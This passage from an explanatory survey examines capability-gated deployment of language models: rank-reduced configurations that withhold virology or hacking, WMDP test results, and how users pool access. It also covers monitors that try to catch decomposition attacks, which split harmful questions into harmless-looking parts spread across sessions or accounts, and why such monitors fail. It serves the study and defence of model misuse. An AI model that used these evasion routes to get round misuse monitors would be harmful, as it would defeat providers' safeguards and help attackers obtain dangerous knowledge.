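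In FORGE's terms, activating the module would be an event with the label {V}, and a pancake recipe would not depend on that event. Wybitul called the method entirely theoretical. GRAM has since shown that a developer can confine much of a domain to a module, but the provider sets each profile's switches in advance instead of tracking which modules each answer uses. With either design, the model could still give users, without a label, any virology it can work out from its shared weights.

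## A lattice of capability profiles in one model, 2026

Filters and monitors leave a model's abilities in place, and GRAM can confine a domain to a removable module only if the developer trains the model that way from the start. In January 2026, Rauba and colleagues proposed taking an ordinary trained model and using less of it for some requests than for others. In September, Vanagas and colleagues extended this to many principals and arranged the restricted versions of the model in a lattice. They could then ask what happens when restrictions accumulate and when users pool their access.

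### Turning a model down

Least privilege is the principle, from 1970s computer security, that every user and program should have only the access its job requires. Rauba and colleagues apply it to the model's internal computations because attackers can get past a filter by repeating a request, but they can't extract an answer the model is unable to compute. If a filter lets a forbidden answer through 1% of the time, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing it.

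The weights in one part of a network form a large table of numbers, W. Rauba and colleagues rewrite the table as an ordered list of components, each of which looks for one pattern in its input and adds one pattern to its output. At privilege level g, the model uses only the first g components:

W(g) = component 1 + component 2 + … + component g

The number of components in use is the table's rank. This mechanism comes from Rauba and van der Schaar's *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Subspace Networks for Large Language Models* (2025), which aimed to save computing power. One model they adapted did half the computing and lost five percentage points in accuracy. Simply deleting components from a finished model ruins it, so they train it further, running it twice at each step, once with all the components and once at a random lower rank. The early components are in use at every rank, so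 training tends to put the most important information there.

Software then has to choose the level for each request. In one test, where the task was to determine whether one string of letters contained another, the software began at the lowest level and moved up only while the model's answer was uncertain. This kept 89% of the full model's accuracy with an average of 14% of the full rank. The same rule would be unsuitable for access control, which needs to limit the level according to who is asking. A model that lacks virology knowledge will give uncertain answers to virology questions, and the software would respond by unlocking higher levels.

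Rauba and colleagues also tested whether lowering the rank removes an ability or only hides it. They asked a model whether sequences of brackets were balanced, but told it to write a poem about the moon instead of answering. They then used a probe, a simple program trained to read the answer from the model's internal activity. At high rank, the probe was almost as accurate as the model is when it answers normally, so the instruction had only hidden the answer. At a rank of 64 or less, out of 2,048, the probe did little better than guessing. This is evidence of removal, but the model could no longer do the task at that rank, and the test didn't require it to keep any other skill.

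Removing only selected capabilities is harder. In a model with 500 million weights, a search found settings that lowered scores in chemistry alone, or in both chemistry and biology, with little effect on other subjects. Rauba and colleagues caution that rank is only a proxy for capability, and that users might recover suppressed abilities through fine-tuning or clever prompts.

### Many dials

Vanagas and colleagues call their version capability-gated deployment. The provider can set the level at each control point separately, and a configuration is the list of these levels. Their main model has 28 layers with three control points each, or 84 in total, so ten levels at each point give 10⁸⁴ configurations.

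One configuration is below another if its level is no higher at any control point. The meet takes the lower level at each point, and the join takes the higher. With two control points, for example:

(3, 9) ∧ (8, 4) = (3, 4)

(3, 9) ∨ (8, 4) = (8, 9)

This lattice is separate from the lattice of capability profiles. A profile lists what a principal should be able to do, while a configuration lists the settings that are supposed to bring that about. In the running example, let L be a configuration that withholds hacking and F one that withholds virology:

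| Cohort | Capability profile | Configuration |
|---|---|---|
| The public | ∅ | L ∧ F |
| The laboratory | {V} | L |
| The security firm | {C} | F |
| The agency | {V, C} | The full model |

The provider has to find L and F by experiment. The mathematics does not guarantee that some configuration will remove hacking without affecting virology.

### When a domain counts as withheld

Three definitions connect the settings to abilities. They use multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing gives 25%.

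- A domain is separated at the output if the model's average accuracy on it is at most 25% plus a small tolerance, ε.
- It is separated in the internal state if no probe of a chosen type can read the answers with an average accuracy above 25% plus a tolerance, δ.
- A set of useful tasks is retained if accuracy on it is at most τ below the full model's.

The moon-poem model satisfies the first definition but not the second. The second definition implies the first, with the same tolerance, if the permitted probes include the model's own method of turning its internal state into an answer.

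A clear advantage of these definitions over noninterference is that a model that works out restricted virology from public textbooks fails the separation test, because it gets the virology questions right. But separation describes an average, so a model could score 26% overall and still answer the most dangerous question correctly every time. Vanagas and colleagues leave a worst-case guarantee as an open problem.

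*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) proves that a representation useful for one task must also reveal something beyond that task's answer, as long as the input never completely rules out any possible answer. A provider therefore can't expect the internal state of the laboratory's model to contain only the information needed to answer each question. But the theorem doesn't specify which extra information leaks, so a provider might still be able to remove one named domain.

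The provider's problem is then to choose a configuration for every principal that sacrifices as little usefulness as possible, under three constraints:

1. Each principal's configuration separates every domain forbidden to that principal, at the output and in the internal state.
2. It also retains the tasks that the principal needs.
3. For each coalition the provider wants to guard against, the join of the members' configurations separates, at the output, every domain forbidden to all of them.

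The third constraint ignores the internal state because a coalition can pool only outputs.

### Restrictions that accumulate

The first theorem of Vanagas and colleagues concerns someone under several restrictions, such as the public in the running example. It assumes that a lower configuration never has higher accuracy. The proof then takes three steps:

1. F separates virology, so its accuracy on virology is at most 25% + ε.
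2. L ∧ F is below F, because it takes the lower level at every control point.
3. By the assumption, the accuracy of L ∧ F on virology is no higher than F's, so it is also at most 25% + ε.

The same argument with L shows that the public can't get hacking answers either. The provider can therefore add restrictions without rechecking the old ones.

The assumption can fail with only two components. Suppose the first adds 2 points to the right answer and the second adds 3 points to a wrong one. The model is right at level 1, where only the first component is active, and wrong at level 2, where both are. Setting the second component to zero would in principle restore everything the model could do at level 1, but a user with query access can't do that.

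Real models behave this way too. Sharma, Ash and Misra (*The Truth is in There*, 2023) reduced the rank of a single layer in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, which raised its accuracy on a set of facts from 13.3% to 24.1%. The full model had often answered with common words such as "the" or "of". *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) links these errors to feed-forward layers, which hold GRAM's modules and the control points here. These layers seem to learn which words usually follow which, and this can override an answer the model has worked out from the context.

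Vanagas and colleagues tested the assumption by turning down one control point at a time and measuring accuracy on several groups of questions. Accuracy rose in 383 of the 2,016 results, by at most 4.3 points. Some of these increases may be due to chance, but the assumption is clearly unsafe as a general rule.

A weaker form of the theorem can still hold, because the proof compares a meet only with the configurations that form it. If a meet never scores more than ξ points above either of them, the tolerance grows from ε to ε + ξ. On questions not used in the search for configurations, the largest such increase was 2.4 points, and none was statistically significant. These results are encouraging, but they cover only the meets that the researchers measured. A provider would still have to test each new meet, which the theorem was meant to make unnecessary.

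### Usefulness that disappears all at once

Useful abilities have no similar protection. Suppose a model chooses the right answer when its margin, the right answer's lead over the best wrong one, is above zero. The full model has a margin of 1 on every biology student's question, and L and F each reduce it by 0.6:

| Configuration | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1 | Right |
| L | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | Right |
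| F | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | Right |
| L ∧ F | 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2 | Wrong |

L or F alone causes no loss in the student's accuracy, but the two together cause a total loss. No formula that uses only the two separate losses can give a useful limit on the combined loss, because it would have to allow for a total loss even when both are zero. This happens even though the effects on the margin add up, because accuracy doesn't drop until the margin crosses zero.

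The example is extreme because every question has the same margin. In the experiment, the model answered 92 questions on subjects close to the hazardous ones correctly under both the biology and the chemistry configurations, but got three of them wrong at the meet. The effect was much larger in the second model that Vanagas and colleagues tested. No single configuration changed its scores on unrelated subjects such as philosophy and law by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered them by 17.1 points.

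Robot-control models have the same problem when skills are removed by a different method. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) subtracted the weight change produced by training on one skill from a model with ten skills. They could remove five of the skills one at a time, and the other skills kept an average of 52% of their normal success rate. When they removed two together, success on the skills they wanted to keep fell to 10%. With three or more, the robot failed at everything, even though they had made each subtraction weaker to compensate.

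A provider therefore has to test the public's configuration on ordinary work, even if the laboratory and the firm are both happy with theirs.

### Two models and half the questions

Vanagas and colleagues used two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM2-1.7B, each with 1.7 billion weights. They first trained each model to work at reduced levels, sometimes with every control point at the same level and sometimes with one to three turned down at random. The hazardous questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks, with 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. They used seven subjects from a general knowledge test to measure what general knowledge each model kept.

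There were too many configurations (10⁸⁴) to try them all, so the researchers used one forward and backward pass through the network to estimate how much each level of each control point would affect each domain. They then measured the promising settings and combined the best ones. They gave no credit for pushing accuracy below 25%, because a model that consistently avoids the right answer must still be able to identify it. They also aimed to keep perplexity on general text within 10% of the full model's.

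Before taking any measurements, they split every set of questions in half. The search used one half, and they read the results on the other half once, at the end. A search that tries many settings will find some that do well on particular questions by luck, and the held-out half shows how much of the result was luck. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, in percentage points:

| Domain withheld | Full model above chance, held-out half | Removed, search half | Removed, held-out half | Still above chance, held-out half |
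|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 40.1 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 36.3 |
| Chemistry | 22.8 | 16.0 | 5.3 | 17.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 16.6 | 3.4 | −1.0 | 17.6 |

On the held-out half, the configuration meant to withhold biology still got about 61% of the biology questions right. The cybersecurity configuration did slightly better on cybersecurity than the full model. It also raised perplexity by 12%, which was over the limit, because the search found no cybersecurity configuration within it.

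SmolLM2-1.7B's biology score fell by 6.1 points, about a quarter of its margin above chance. Its cybersecurity score fell by 2.5 points, and its chemistry score rose by 4.1.

### How far from chance

Under the theorem about accumulating restrictions, a separated domain stays separated as more restrictions are added. With a tolerance of five points, none of these configurations separates its domain, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. A tolerance of 37 points would make the premise true for biology, but then a model that gets 61% of the answers right would count as separated. All three sets of restrictions together lowered scores by only 6.1 points in biology, 9.0 in chemistry and 0.3 in cybersecurity.

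Chance (25%) is a harsh standard for this test. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gave three large models the answer options for the WMDP biology questions without the questions themselves, and they still scored between 50% and 55%. A smaller model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data scored 39.9% with the questions included. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that some of the cybersecurity answers are also easy to guess from their length or wording. About 40% may therefore be a fairer target for biology than 25%, though 61% is far above both.

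The configurations also aren't specific to the domains they are named after. These are the points that each one removed on the held-out half:

| Configuration meant to withhold | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Chemistry | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.8 | 4.9 | −1.0 |

Biology scores fall by almost the same amount in every row. If WMDP biology stands in for V, the laboratory would get the cybersecurity configuration and the firm the biology one. Both configurations lose 3.8 points on biology, although only the firm's is supposed to lose any, and the laboratory's keeps all its hacking knowledge. Differences of a point or so could easily be chance with this many questions, but there is no sign in the table of the diamond that the provider wanted.

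Cybersecurity may look more resistant than it is, because the full model got only 43% of the cybersecurity questions right, and a restriction can't make it fail questions it already got wrong. When Vanagas and colleagues compared 87 questions from each domain that the full model had answered correctly, cybersecurity was about as easy to disrupt as biology, and chemistry was easier than both. They don't know whether the remaining difficulty comes from knowledge spread over many control points, from the order of the components, or from parts of the network that the control points don't reach.

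### The detector that failed

A lower score might also mean that the model still has the answer but no longer gives it. For comparison, the researchers built a perfect filter by scrambling the full model's four answer letters after it finished computing, which made the answers wrong but left the knowledge intact. They then measured how much more the answer scores fell than a probe's readings. On the held-out half, this gap was 13% of the perfect filter's gap for biology, 7% for chemistry and −5% for cybersecurity.

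The little knowledge that disappeared from the model's answers therefore seems to have disappeared from its internal state too. But the probe can't show that the knowledge is gone, because it misses knowledge the model can use. On chemistry, it read the right answer from the full model only 34.3% of the time, while the model itself scored 47.8%.

An outside auditor with only query access can't run a probe. Vanagas and colleagues had hoped that auditors could use meets instead. If adding a second restriction brings the biology answers back, the first restriction had presumably only hidden them. The researchers predicted that the configurations with the largest gaps between answers and probe results would also recover the most biology answers when combined with others.

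The correlation across 13 configurations was 0.88 on the search half and −0.39 on the held-out half, where it was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the search had inflated both quantities on the half it used, and they reported the detector as a failure. Without the held-out half, they would have mistaken it for a working method of auditing models by query access.

### What pooled answers can do

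Adding restrictions preserves separation, but joining two configurations may not. Suppose the provider withholds nuclear physics, N, from both the laboratory and the firm. The model can answer questions about N only when two control points are at their full levels. The laboratory's configuration turns down the first and the firm's turns down the second, so the model can't answer under either. Their join has both points at full level, so the model can answer. The provider therefore has to check the join separately, even when both configurations are safe on their own.

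The laboratory and the firm don't have the joined model, however. They have two sets of answers, and here both are wrong. Vanagas and colleagues state that a coalition "realises the join", but their proof establishes something weaker:

1. If one member can answer a question, the coalition can answer it by asking that member.
2. The coalition therefore scores at least as well as its best member in every domain.
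3. The join is the lowest configuration that is above all the members' configurations.

The second step gives a minimum for what pooling achieves, but no step gives a maximum. Members can compare answers, divide a hard question into parts or add what they already know, and the joined model's score on single questions doesn't limit what they can achieve in these ways.

A join can score lower than one of its members, because lower privilege sometimes raises accuracy. The cybersecurity and biology configurations turn down different control points, so their join is exactly the full model. The cybersecurity configuration scored one point above the full model on cybersecurity, so a coalition with both configurations could beat the join by using only that one. The difference is about ten questions in a thousand and could be luck, but a provider still can't treat the joined model's test score as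 a ceiling on the coalition's accuracy.

### A cleared member who relays answers

The coalition constraint also covers less than it seems to, because it applies only to domains forbidden to every member:

| Coalition | Domains forbidden to every member | What the join must separate |
|---|---|---|
| The public and the laboratory | C | C |
| The public and the firm | V | V |
| The laboratory and the firm | None | Nothing |
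| Anyone and the agency | None | Nothing |

The constraint covers only capabilities forbidden to both groups, so it doesn't apply when a laboratory member forwards virology answers to a member of the public. The provider withholds V from the public but allows the laboratory to have it. If the laboratory and the firm trade answers, each gets everything the provider withheld from it, even though the provider's choice of configurations still satisfies every constraint.

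In this example the constraint adds nothing, even in the first two rows. The public's configuration, L ∧ F, is below the laboratory's, so their join is L, which already has to withhold hacking. The constraint would matter if the provider had searched for the public's configuration separately, because it might not be below L. It would also matter for a domain like N, which the provider withholds from both the laboratory and the firm.

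A stricter constraint might require the join to separate every domain forbidden to any member, but no configuration could meet it. Suppose the laboratory needs a model that scores 65% on virology. The join with the public's configuration is at or above the laboratory's, so if less privilege never raises accuracy, the join also scores at least 65%, while separation would require a score close to 25%. The provider therefore cannot both give the laboratory virology and guarantee that the coalition lacks it. To stop the forwarding, it would have to rely on a contract or detect that the two accounts are working together.

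### A label for V and C together

The provider may worry most about tasks that need both domains, such as an attack on the computers that control a high-containment virus laboratory. It could treat these tasks as a domain of their own, X, and unlock X only for the agency. This has the same purpose as the special top label in the lattice version of the Chinese Wall. The laboratory and the firm together no longer have the agency's profile:

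{V} ∨ {C} = {V, C}, but the agency now has {V, C, X}

The laboratory's forbidden domains are now C and X, and the firm's are V and X. Because X is forbidden to both, the coalition constraint applies to them for the first time and requires their join to separate X.

The old configurations would probably fail. Of the four joins that Vanagas and colleagues measured, three were exactly the full model, which is what the agency uses. The provider needs a further restriction, R, that withholds X, and it has to apply R to both the laboratory and the firm. Because meets and joins of configurations are just minimums and maximums at each control point,

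(L ∧ R) ∨ (F ∧ R) = (L ∨ F) ∧ R

The right-hand side is at or below R. If less privilege never raises accuracy, the join therefore can't do X either.

R might be very hard to find because it has to remove the ability to combine virology with hacking while preserving the laboratory's virology and the firm's hacking. Even if R and L each do little harm to virology, the two together might ruin it, as the margin example shows.

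The new label also applies only to what the model does. A virologist and a penetration tester can still combine the answers each of their profiles allows, and the provider can't label that combination unless it knows the two are in contact.

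## Users who pool their access, 1995 to 2026

A provider often has no idea that a virologist and a penetration tester know each other. Its policy can still cover them, but the provider has to decide what kind of pooling it wants to prevent. Three kinds matter here:

- **Relaying:** a laboratory member who is cleared for V passes a virology answer to a member of the public.
- **Combining:** two users each have part of something that neither is allowed to have. For example, two biology students might each have two of the four mundane answers that together carry the label {V}.
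- **Multiple accounts:** one person collects the parts through several accounts.

### What the policy has to promise

Let H₁, H₂ and so on be the answers that each member of a coalition has received. A rule against combining could be

label(H₁ ∪ H₂ ∪ …) ⊆ profile₁ ∪ profile₂ ∪ …

The pooled answers may carry only domains that at least one member is cleared for. The two students break this rule because their pooled label is {V} and both their profiles are empty.

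Like the coalition constraint on configurations, this rule doesn't cover relaying, because the laboratory's profile already contains V. The policy therefore needs a separate rule about who may receive answers from the laboratory, and what happens to the laboratory's access if anyone else gets them.

The rule against combining is too permissive when one person has multiple accounts. Someone with one account at the laboratory and another at the firm could have both V and C, even if the provider never meant anyone outside the agency to have both. The policy has to treat the person as the principal, compare all their answers with a single profile, and state how the provider will decide that two accounts belong to the same person.

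The policy also has to name the largest coalition it promises to resist. Suppose the provider lets each account have at most m of the four mundane answers. Then c accounts can have at most c × m between them, and the provider needs that number to stay below four:

| Accounts the policy resists | Answers each account may have |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 or 3 | 1 |
| 4 or more | 0 |

The provider could instead withhold one answer from the whole public. That works against public coalitions of any size, but then no biology student can get the answer.

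### Access that left the group

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of its restricted cybersecurity model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat had access from the day of the announcement, partly because one of them was a contractor for Anthropic. *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (Arab News, 2026) says they used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems, and The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

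David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. A policy that lists 40 principals can therefore depend on the conduct of thousands of people. This case was also easier to deal with than relayed answers, because a provider can cut off unauthorised access when it discovers it but can't take back an answer it has already given.

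Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a much larger case of multiple accounts. Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. It connected the accounts through network addresses, payment methods, the timing of requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It then tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. A provider that offers researchers special access may therefore attract impostors seeking that access.

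Those campaigns were enormous. Someone who needs only four answers leaves far less for a provider to find.

### Keys that cannot be combined

Cryptographers can prove that some kinds of pooling fail. Attribute-based encryption locks a file so that only a person with the right attributes can open it. In *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption*, by Bethencourt, Sahai and Waters, whoever encrypts the file sets the condition for opening it, such as "V and C". The file stays confidential even if somebody breaks into the server that stores it.

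*Multi-authority Attribute Based Encryption* gives an example in which a reader needs two of three attributes to open a file. Alice has a Rhode Island driving licence and Bob is a student at Brown University. They have two attributes between them, but they should not be able to open the file by combining their keys. An earlier scheme prevents this by splitting a secret differently for each user.

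A toy version shows why that works. Let the secret be 7, and give each user a random straight line that has the value 7 at x = 0. The attribute V gives the user the line's value at x = 1, and C gives its value at x = 2:

| User | Line (kept from the user) | Value for V | Value for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency | 7 + 2x | 9 | 11 |
| The laboratory | 7 + 3x | 10 | None |
| The security firm | 7 + 5x | None | 17 |

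The agency has two points on the same line. The values rise by 2 from x = 1 to x = 2, so the value at x = 0 is 9 − 2 = 7. If the laboratory and the firm combine their points, the values rise by 7, and they get 10 − 7 = 3, which is wrong. More laboratories and firms wouldn't help, because each would bring a point on a new line. Real schemes hide the arithmetic so that the agency can open the file without learning the secret.

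This protection works against coalitions of any size, even if nobody knows who is in them. It also covers a person with accounts at both the laboratory and the firm. It does not prevent relaying, since an agency employee who opens the file can email the contents to anyone.

Model answers have no equivalent protection, because they are already readable text. Two users can combine a virology answer given to one with a hacking answer given to the other as easily as if one user had received both. A provider could encrypt a library of restricted papers in this way, but the protection would end once the model turned a paper into an answer.

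### Marks that identify a leaker

Another approach lets people copy the material but makes the copies traceable. In *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* (1995), Boneh and Shaw studied how a distributor can hide a different pattern of marks in each user's copy of a document, film or program. Users who compare their copies can find the places where the marks differ and change them. The usual assumption is that they can't change a mark that is the same in all their copies, because they can't find it.

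*Robust Fingerprint of Location Trajectories Under Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a small Boneh–Shaw code for four users, in which each mark is a 0 or a 1:

| User | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 000 | 111 | 111 |
| 3 | 000 | 000 | 111 |
| 4 | 000 | 000 | 000 |

The distributor scatters the nine marks through the document in a secret order. If users 1 and 3 compare copies, they find six differences, but they can't tell which belong to block 1 and which to block 2. Only user 2's copy distinguishes those blocks. So if the two blocks look very different in a leaked copy, user 2 was probably involved. Three marks per block are too few to rule out chance, so a practical code needs longer blocks.

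*An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (2010) reports Boneh and Shaw's proof that, once two users may collude, no fingerprinting code that uses only 0s and 1s can always identify a guilty user without any risk of accusing an innocent one. For example, a forged copy could set each mark to whichever value appears in at least two of three users' copies. Any two of those users could have made it, because at every position at least one of them has the value needed. No user belongs to all three pairs, so accusing any one of them might be wrong.

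Codes therefore allow a small chance of error, and their guarantees hold only for coalitions up to a chosen size, c. The length of Boneh and Shaw's code grows with c⁴. A later design by Tardos reduced this to c², and *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019) notes that c² is the slowest growth possible. The most efficient versions need roughly 2c² ln n marks for n users. With 1,000 users, that is about 1,400 marks for a coalition of ten and 5,500 for one of twenty.

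A provider could hide marks in a model's choice between equally good words. An answer with 50 such choices could identify one careless person who forwards it unchanged, but it is far too short to identify a member of a coalition of ten. The assumption about marks is also less likely to hold for knowledge than for films. Someone who has understood the answer about mutation M can explain it in new words, which removes all the marks, so fingerprints might help a provider trace a relayed document but not information that someone has reworded.

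### Memory across conversations

The provider can't make answers useless to a coalition, but it can try to detect when someone is collecting them. A filter that checks one conversation at a time is poorly suited to this. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) studied the problem using dangerous questions that leading models refuse and weaker models can't answer. Only 50 biology questions remained from 4,800 candidates in biology and cybersecurity. They split the questions into harmless-looking parts and tested whether detectors could distinguish these from parts of questions that models answer freely.

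A detector's score here is how often it rates a harmful item above a harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard, an openly available safety filter, scored 0.60 when it classified one prompt at a time. Training it on examples of this exact attack raised its score to 0.76.

The researchers then extended the detector to keep up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, from a history of as many as 400, and had a language model judge them together. The score rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a much smaller one. False alarms increased considerably when harmful prompts were a small part of a user's history.

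Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, keep a record of what the user has obtained instead of what the user has asked. Experts first list the components of each kind of attack. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's output and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). Magnet then combines the sessions, so that a component counts as present if any session produced it. For the four mundane virology answers, a user's record might be:

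| Session | Components obtained |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1000 |
| Tuesday | 0010 |
| Friday | 0010 |
| Total | 1010 |

This user has two of the four components. Magnet flags a user whose total reaches a chosen fraction of the list for any attack. In lattice terms, the total is the join of the sessions, and the experts' list provides a label for the whole collection, which the individual answers lack.

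Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios, a mixture of attacks, failed attacks and ordinary conversations:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | About 95% |

Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions, and Magnet did only slightly better than the simpler memory. If half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet's figures imply about six false alarms among 168 harmless scenarios, or 3.6%. That rate would be far too high for a public service. With a million users, of whom 100 are attackers, Magnet would catch 75 attackers and flag about 36,000 honest people. The real number of honest people flagged might be lower, because the harmless scenarios included failed attacks, which probably look more suspicious than ordinary use.

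Magnet's totals also never fall, so a biology student who collects all four components over a three-year degree might look the same as an attacker who collects them in a week. This is the same label creep that affects files, applied to people. The provider could let old components expire, but then it would miss a patient attacker.

The experiments covered only phishing and a simple incendiary weapon, and Magnet detects only attacks that the experts have listed. Magnet also tracks a single user ID, and the 2025 benchmark similarly assumes that the provider can trace every query to one user.

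### Memory across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that looks across accounts. They cite a cyber-espionage campaign against about 30 targets, which Anthropic identified by putting together evidence from separate sessions. Their monitor tries to do this in time to stop the attack:

1. An ordinary filter gives each request a suspicion score.
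2. The monitor places the request in a group with similar requests from other accounts.
3. If the request itself is suspicious enough, or its group has accumulated enough suspicious material, a language model reads the related conversations together.
4. The language model allows or refuses the new request.

The third step is expensive but rare, so about 99% of requests had almost no extra delay. The researchers hid cyberattacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations:

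| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

An attack counted as detected if the monitor refused at least one harmful request, so these rates don't measure how many attacks were prevented. A large provider would also have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

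The monitor groups requests by similarity, but similarity is only indirect evidence that users are working together. Thirty biology students with the same coursework would probably end up in one group. A virologist and a penetration tester who were pooling their access might not, because their questions have little in common.

### Two worlds with the same logs

A better monitor can't remove this uncertainty entirely. Suppose a provider receives one virology question from each of three accounts it can't link, and the three answers together carry the label {V}. The accounts might belong to three students who never meet, or to people who combine the answers. The provider would see the same questions, times and account details in both cases.

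The argument in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* then goes as follows:

1. The monitor's decisions depend only on the logs and perhaps some random numbers.
2. The logs are the same in both worlds, so with the same random numbers the decisions are the same too.
3. If the monitor releases all three answers to the students, it also releases them to the coalition.

A monitor that refuses one of the three answers 30% of the time therefore stops 30% of these coalitions and refuses an answer to 30% of these groups of honest students. A better classifier might recognise that the answers add up to V, but it can't detect whether anyone combines them. The same limit applies to anything else the provider computes from the logs, including conversation summaries and readings of the model's internal activity.

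The paper's general result is that no defence that relies only on such logs can both reliably stop attackers and rarely refuse honest users if the attackers can use accounts the provider can't link and can try again after a refusal.

Monitoring is still useful because many coalitions leave traces the provider can act on, as the operators of the 24,000 accounts did. The argument applies to coalitions that look just like honest users. For those, the provider needs information from outside the logs or some control over what happens to the answers.

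### Evidence from outside the logs

Verifying identity is the most direct remedy for multiple accounts. If the provider knows that three accounts belong to one person, it can merge their histories and apply the rule about collections. Identity checks do much less to stop different people from combining what they obtain, because two students with valid passports can still email each other.

The checks also exclude people without suitable documents and leave the provider with a record of who asked about which viruses. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through weaker evidence, such as payment details, devices and network addresses. This requires less from users but can treat strangers as one person, for instance when a whole university shares a network address. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* mentions privacy-preserving credentials, which could in principle show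 that a person has only one account without revealing their name. Somebody would still have to issue the credentials and decide who qualifies.

Contracts are more useful than identity checks for preventing relaying, because the provider already knows who the laboratory is and can withdraw its access. But a contract is not evidence of compliance, so the provider would need to audit the laboratory's records of who received each answer. Those records could show whether the laboratory had relayed answers, even if the provider's request logs would look the same either way. They would miss any answer that an employee repeated over the telephone. They would also expose unpublished research, and a small laboratory might not be able to afford to keep them.

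Monitoring across sessions conflicts with privacy more directly, because the provider has to keep some information from earlier sessions. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes an Anthropic system that combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention. A provider could also delete the conversations and keep only a record like Magnet's, with one digit per component. That would reveal much less about the user, but a student flagged by mistake would have no transcript to support an appeal.

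Anthropic already shares technical indicators of fraudulent accounts with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. If providers also compared lists of approved customers, they could spot a company that has hacking access from one provider and virology access from another. The drawback is that several companies would then know what dangerous work legitimate customers do.

The provider could instead limit what users can take away. A laboratory might run its virology work in a sealed environment and export only results that a reviewer has approved. This makes it harder to relay or combine files, and the provider doesn't have to discover who knows whom. It also slows the research and leaves the reviewer to decide what is safe to release. A few dozen licensed laboratories might accept those conditions, but imposing them on every biology student would be impractical.
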